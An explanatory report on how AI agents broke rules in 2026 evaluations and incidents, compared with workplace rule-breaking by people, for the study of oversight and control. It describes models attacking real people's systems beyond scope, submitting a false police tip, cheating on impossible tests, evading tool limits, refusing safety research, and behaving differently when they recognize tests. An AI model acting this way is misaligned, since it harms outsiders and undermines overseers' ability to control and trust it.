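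On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but until then no system had monitored the exercise itself. AISI has since been adding finer controls on internet access, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each exercise has a permitted solution.

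### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) therefore examines the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended and respects its limits.

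In a longer technical paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary of past work that the model relied on just before it submitted the malicious code. They added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated responses in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

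After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even after 16 it went ahead in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the prohibition clearly reduced attacks much more than the information had. Such a rule would normally appear in the user's instructions rather than in a summary, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would work there.

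Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, but its written reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in an alignment test, which could partly explain its better result.

Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor way to find out. The models answered correctly about the harm and then acted differently. This differs somewhat from the problem researchers had with the Dutch hospital staff who denied sharing logins, since those staff probably gave false answers about their conduct.

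Anthropic had to revise its conclusions for a similar reason. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left it open. Anthropic first said the models had apparently believed everything was simulated. In September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The models' reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

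One model had stopped its attack as soon as it recognized in its reasoning that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

### Unwanted forms and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes less serious conduct. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and avoided limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified each agency.

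According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic called most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it gets around a restriction instead of stopping. That is close to Alter's definition of a workaround. The examples show that this happens in several kinds of work, but not how often.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model filled in the form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. This case drew the most attention, but it was probably not a workaround.

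Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Nothing blocked the model, so the case is more like that of the Australian children whose age no platform had checked. Most people would have understood that a false murder tip is destructive, but the rule left that judgement to the model.

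Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but it probably did not harm the case, because their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

Anthropic's log was accurate, but nobody acted on it. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such conduct. It is also changing how it trains its models.

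### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

Incidents show what agents can do, but measuring how often they break a rule requires many comparable cases. One method is to give agents a task they cannot complete without breaking a rule and count how many complete it.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether AI agents kept to their instructions on programming problems. Each problem had a written specification and a set of automatic tests, and the researchers altered a test to contradict the specification. For example, the specification might ask for a program that recognizes prime numbers while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A program could pass every test only by violating the specification, so the researchers called the pass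 rate the "cheating rate".

On realistic problems involving several files, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when the researchers had changed one expected answer, and in 54% when they had added a test that contradicted another. On short, self-contained problems with one changed answer, it cheated in only 2.9%. Failed attempts to cheat count as honest, so GPT-5 may have tried to cheat more often than these figures show.

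The experiment also measured how well different limits worked. The last column below gives the share of the cheating that each change prevented, which is a simple measure of its real reach:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | 99% |
| Stricter instructions, realistic problems | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 18% |
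| Stricter instructions, realistic problems | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | 9% |
| A way to hand the task to a person, realistic problems | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | 83% |
| A way to hand the task to a person, realistic problems | o3 (OpenAI) | 49% | 12% | 76% |

All these figures come from problems with contradictory tests. The same kind of instruction that almost eliminated cheating on short problems did little on realistic ones, so a developer who tested it only on short problems would badly overestimate how well it works.

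In the main experiment, the instructions told agents to stop if they found a faulty test, but the software kept reporting failures and giving them another turn. The researchers then added a phrase that an agent could submit to end the task and call for a person. This option reduced performance on ordinary, solvable problems only slightly, so agents were not using it to avoid work. It worked much better for the OpenAI models than for Claude Opus 4.1, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

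Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating almost to zero, but they also did worse on the honest versions of the problems because they had less information. Giving them read-only access to the tests preserved legitimate performance but left other ways to cheat.

One real incident also suggests that agents need a way to stop. According to Anthropic's September assessment, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its exercise. Anthropic has studied that case less closely than the others, and a single case can't show that an exit would have prevented the break-in.

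Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution before running it. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also recommends writing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a description turns out to be false, the agent has no rule to follow and some reason to doubt everything else it has read.

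### Newer models and doubtful zeros

More recent tests use hacking exercises rather than programming problems. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. OpenAI built a similar test with difficult or impossible tasks, based on an earlier incident involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the public version's safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

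These are large improvements, but they could partly reflect the models getting better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on a real network, or they might wrongly state that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays because the model recognized the simulation too often for the results to be reliable. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's result of zero, although it came from a different test.

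Finding no violations is also weaker evidence when there are fewer runs. If an agent stays within its limits in all of 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be about 3%.

Such tests produce much higher rates than a company's general records. After its first three disclosures, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found four incidents of this severity, involving seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. But only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of internet access, and fewer still can have involved an agent with a blocked goal and no safeguards. The 80% applies to agents in that position, while the one in 69 million is an average that includes a great many runs where the agent was never in it. To estimate the risk for a particular use, an investigator would also need to know how often agents in that use meet an impossible task.

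### Doing less than asked

An agent can also stay within every limit and still do the work badly, like employees in a go-slow, who deliberately work below their usual pace. But those employees usually want something from their employer, so they need the employer to notice. An agent could hold back without any outward sign.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preliminary version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research. Refusals are inconvenient, but a manager can see them and either challenge them or give the work to somebody else.

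Hidden underperformance would be much harder to confirm. Suppose an agent completes 20% of the graded items on one kind of work but holds back on another, equally difficult kind and completes 10%. It would fail most items of either kind, so a single failure would be very weak evidence that it was holding back. An investigator would need about 200 graded items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, assuming that the items are independent. An employer who looked only at completed work would be unable to distinguish the underperformance from slow progress on a difficult project.

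### People who approve an agent's requests

Many agents ask for a person's permission before taking a risky step. That person is an intermediary who can approve or refuse, like the sub-district officers in Karnataka who approved almost every request for an exempt day. If users also approve almost every request, asking for permission adds a delay but very little control.

The 2026 reports contain evidence of both careful and careless review. The open-source maintainer rejected Mythos 5's code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only on an isolated system. AISI warned that the margin had sometimes been narrow because it depended on people's vigilance. At Anthropic, software flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training too long. Like people answering an agent's requests, those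 reviewers had to decide whether each warning in a long series was worth stopping for, and some of them got it wrong even though checking was their job.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A user who approves 990 may have refused exactly the ten dangerous ones, or may have refused ten harmless ones and approved every dangerous one. An employer can check how careful users are by occasionally inserting a test request that a careful user would refuse but that can't do any damage if approved, and counting how many users approve it.

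Asking people for approval less often should help, because if nearly all requests are harmless, people will probably learn to approve them without reading, as they did with browser warnings. Software could decide instead. Anthropic's coding product uses automatic checks for this, and when Anthropic tested them against its three main incidents, it found that they would have blocked two. Its filters against cyberattacks would have blocked all three, but the testers had been running the models without them.

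### How far the comparison with people holds

Agents resemble people most closely when something blocks their task. Nurses skipped more scans when they had more patients, and agents cheated when the tests were impossible to pass. Giving GPT-5 and o3 a usable way to report the problem reduced their rule-breaking. A quicker route to the pharmacist might have done the same in the nursing homes where staff split up excessive doses. A hospital's break-glass override lets a doctor finish the job, but an agent that can only hand back its task may leave urgent work undone, so its employer needs somebody available to take over.

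Differences in motive are harder to assess. An employee may want money, an easier day or someone else to take the blame. In its September assessment, Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing anything beyond their assigned exercise. AISI likewise attributed the deception in its incident to persistence with the task. This removes some familiar reasons for breaking rules, such as greed, but it also means an agent can do serious harm without any hostile aim. The refusals that Souly and colleagues recorded suggest that conflicts over the work itself are also possible.

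Researchers can investigate an agent's behaviour much more thoroughly than a person's because they can rerun the same situation with details changed, which they can't do with a nurse's shift, for example. AISI could return Mythos 5 to the moment before the attack, add either one fact or 16, and see what changed. Such reruns make the causes of rule-breaking easier to find, provided the model behaves the same way in a simulation as it would outside one.

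Records are another advantage. A hospital's log doesn't show a spoken order or a detached scanner, while an agent's transcript can include every command and the reasoning the model wrote down before it. But that written reasoning may be incomplete. In AISI's replays, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. And an employer can record an agent's work only if the agent runs on a system the employer controls, which rules out an assistant on somebody's private phone.

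The transcripts would also take people far too long to read. At three minutes each, the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first scan flagged would take 460,000 hours, or about 250 working years, so Anthropic used Claude to review them. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed a whole set with internet access, including the January incident. Complete records therefore help only if another system can search them reliably. A new Anthropic monitor that reviews reasoning after the event would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, although Anthropic's live blocking reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

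Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work per run, with no break for an employer to notice that something was wrong, so a review the next morning could easily come too late. But every step an agent takes passes through software, which can stop a command before it runs, whereas a hospital has no such way to stop a nurse from sticking a patient's barcode on a doorframe.

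Running many copies of an agent mostly makes control harder. If an agent breaks a serious rule once in 100,000 tasks, a company that runs a million tasks a day will see about ten violations daily. A person with the same failure rate might never commit one in a career. Copies also tend to fail in the same way. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the fictional target, whereas one of four employees might have objected. AISI's case shows that runs can also pass things on to later runs, much as experienced nurses teach new colleagues how to get around faulty equipment.

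Penalties are much less useful against agents than against people. A speed camera deters even drivers it would never have caught, but an agent has no wages to lose, and dismissing it doesn't deter the next copy. Some models behave better when their reasoning mentions a possible test, which is the nearest equivalent to deterrence. But this may have no effect in ordinary work, where the model has no reason to suspect a test, and it makes test results misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model has stated that the situation is simulated. Good conduct from a model that has recognized the test deserves less weight.

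Developers can retrain a model once and replace every copy. Managers of people have no close equivalent. A hospital, for example, has to persuade its nurses one at a time, and they may go back to old habits. The fall from 80% to 30% between Mythos 5 and its successors shows that a model's conduct can improve within months, and Anthropic found that adding training on alignment reduced biased reasoning.

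Flawed training tasks can also teach an agent to exceed its limits. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks from its own stock that were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting agent was more willing than the original model to attack other organizations' systems to complete its work. When Anthropic paused changes to its training tasks for about a month in the spring of 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults, including broken tasks and ways to cheat. An employer that rewarded staff for passing easily faked checks would have a similar problem, but not in every employee at once.

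An agent should be easier to control than a person when it runs on the employer's own system, software can block its actions, and it can hand back an impossible task. It is likely to be harder to control when it has open internet access and the main safeguard is an instruction or a person who reads the log later. AISI's exercise allowed open internet access and included no such instruction.

Retraining also makes it risky to judge an agent by one measure. An agent that gave up on every task would never break its limits, so a developer who counted only broken limits could end up with an agent that gives up too easily. Developers therefore need to test how much work each new version does as well as whether it keeps to its limits.
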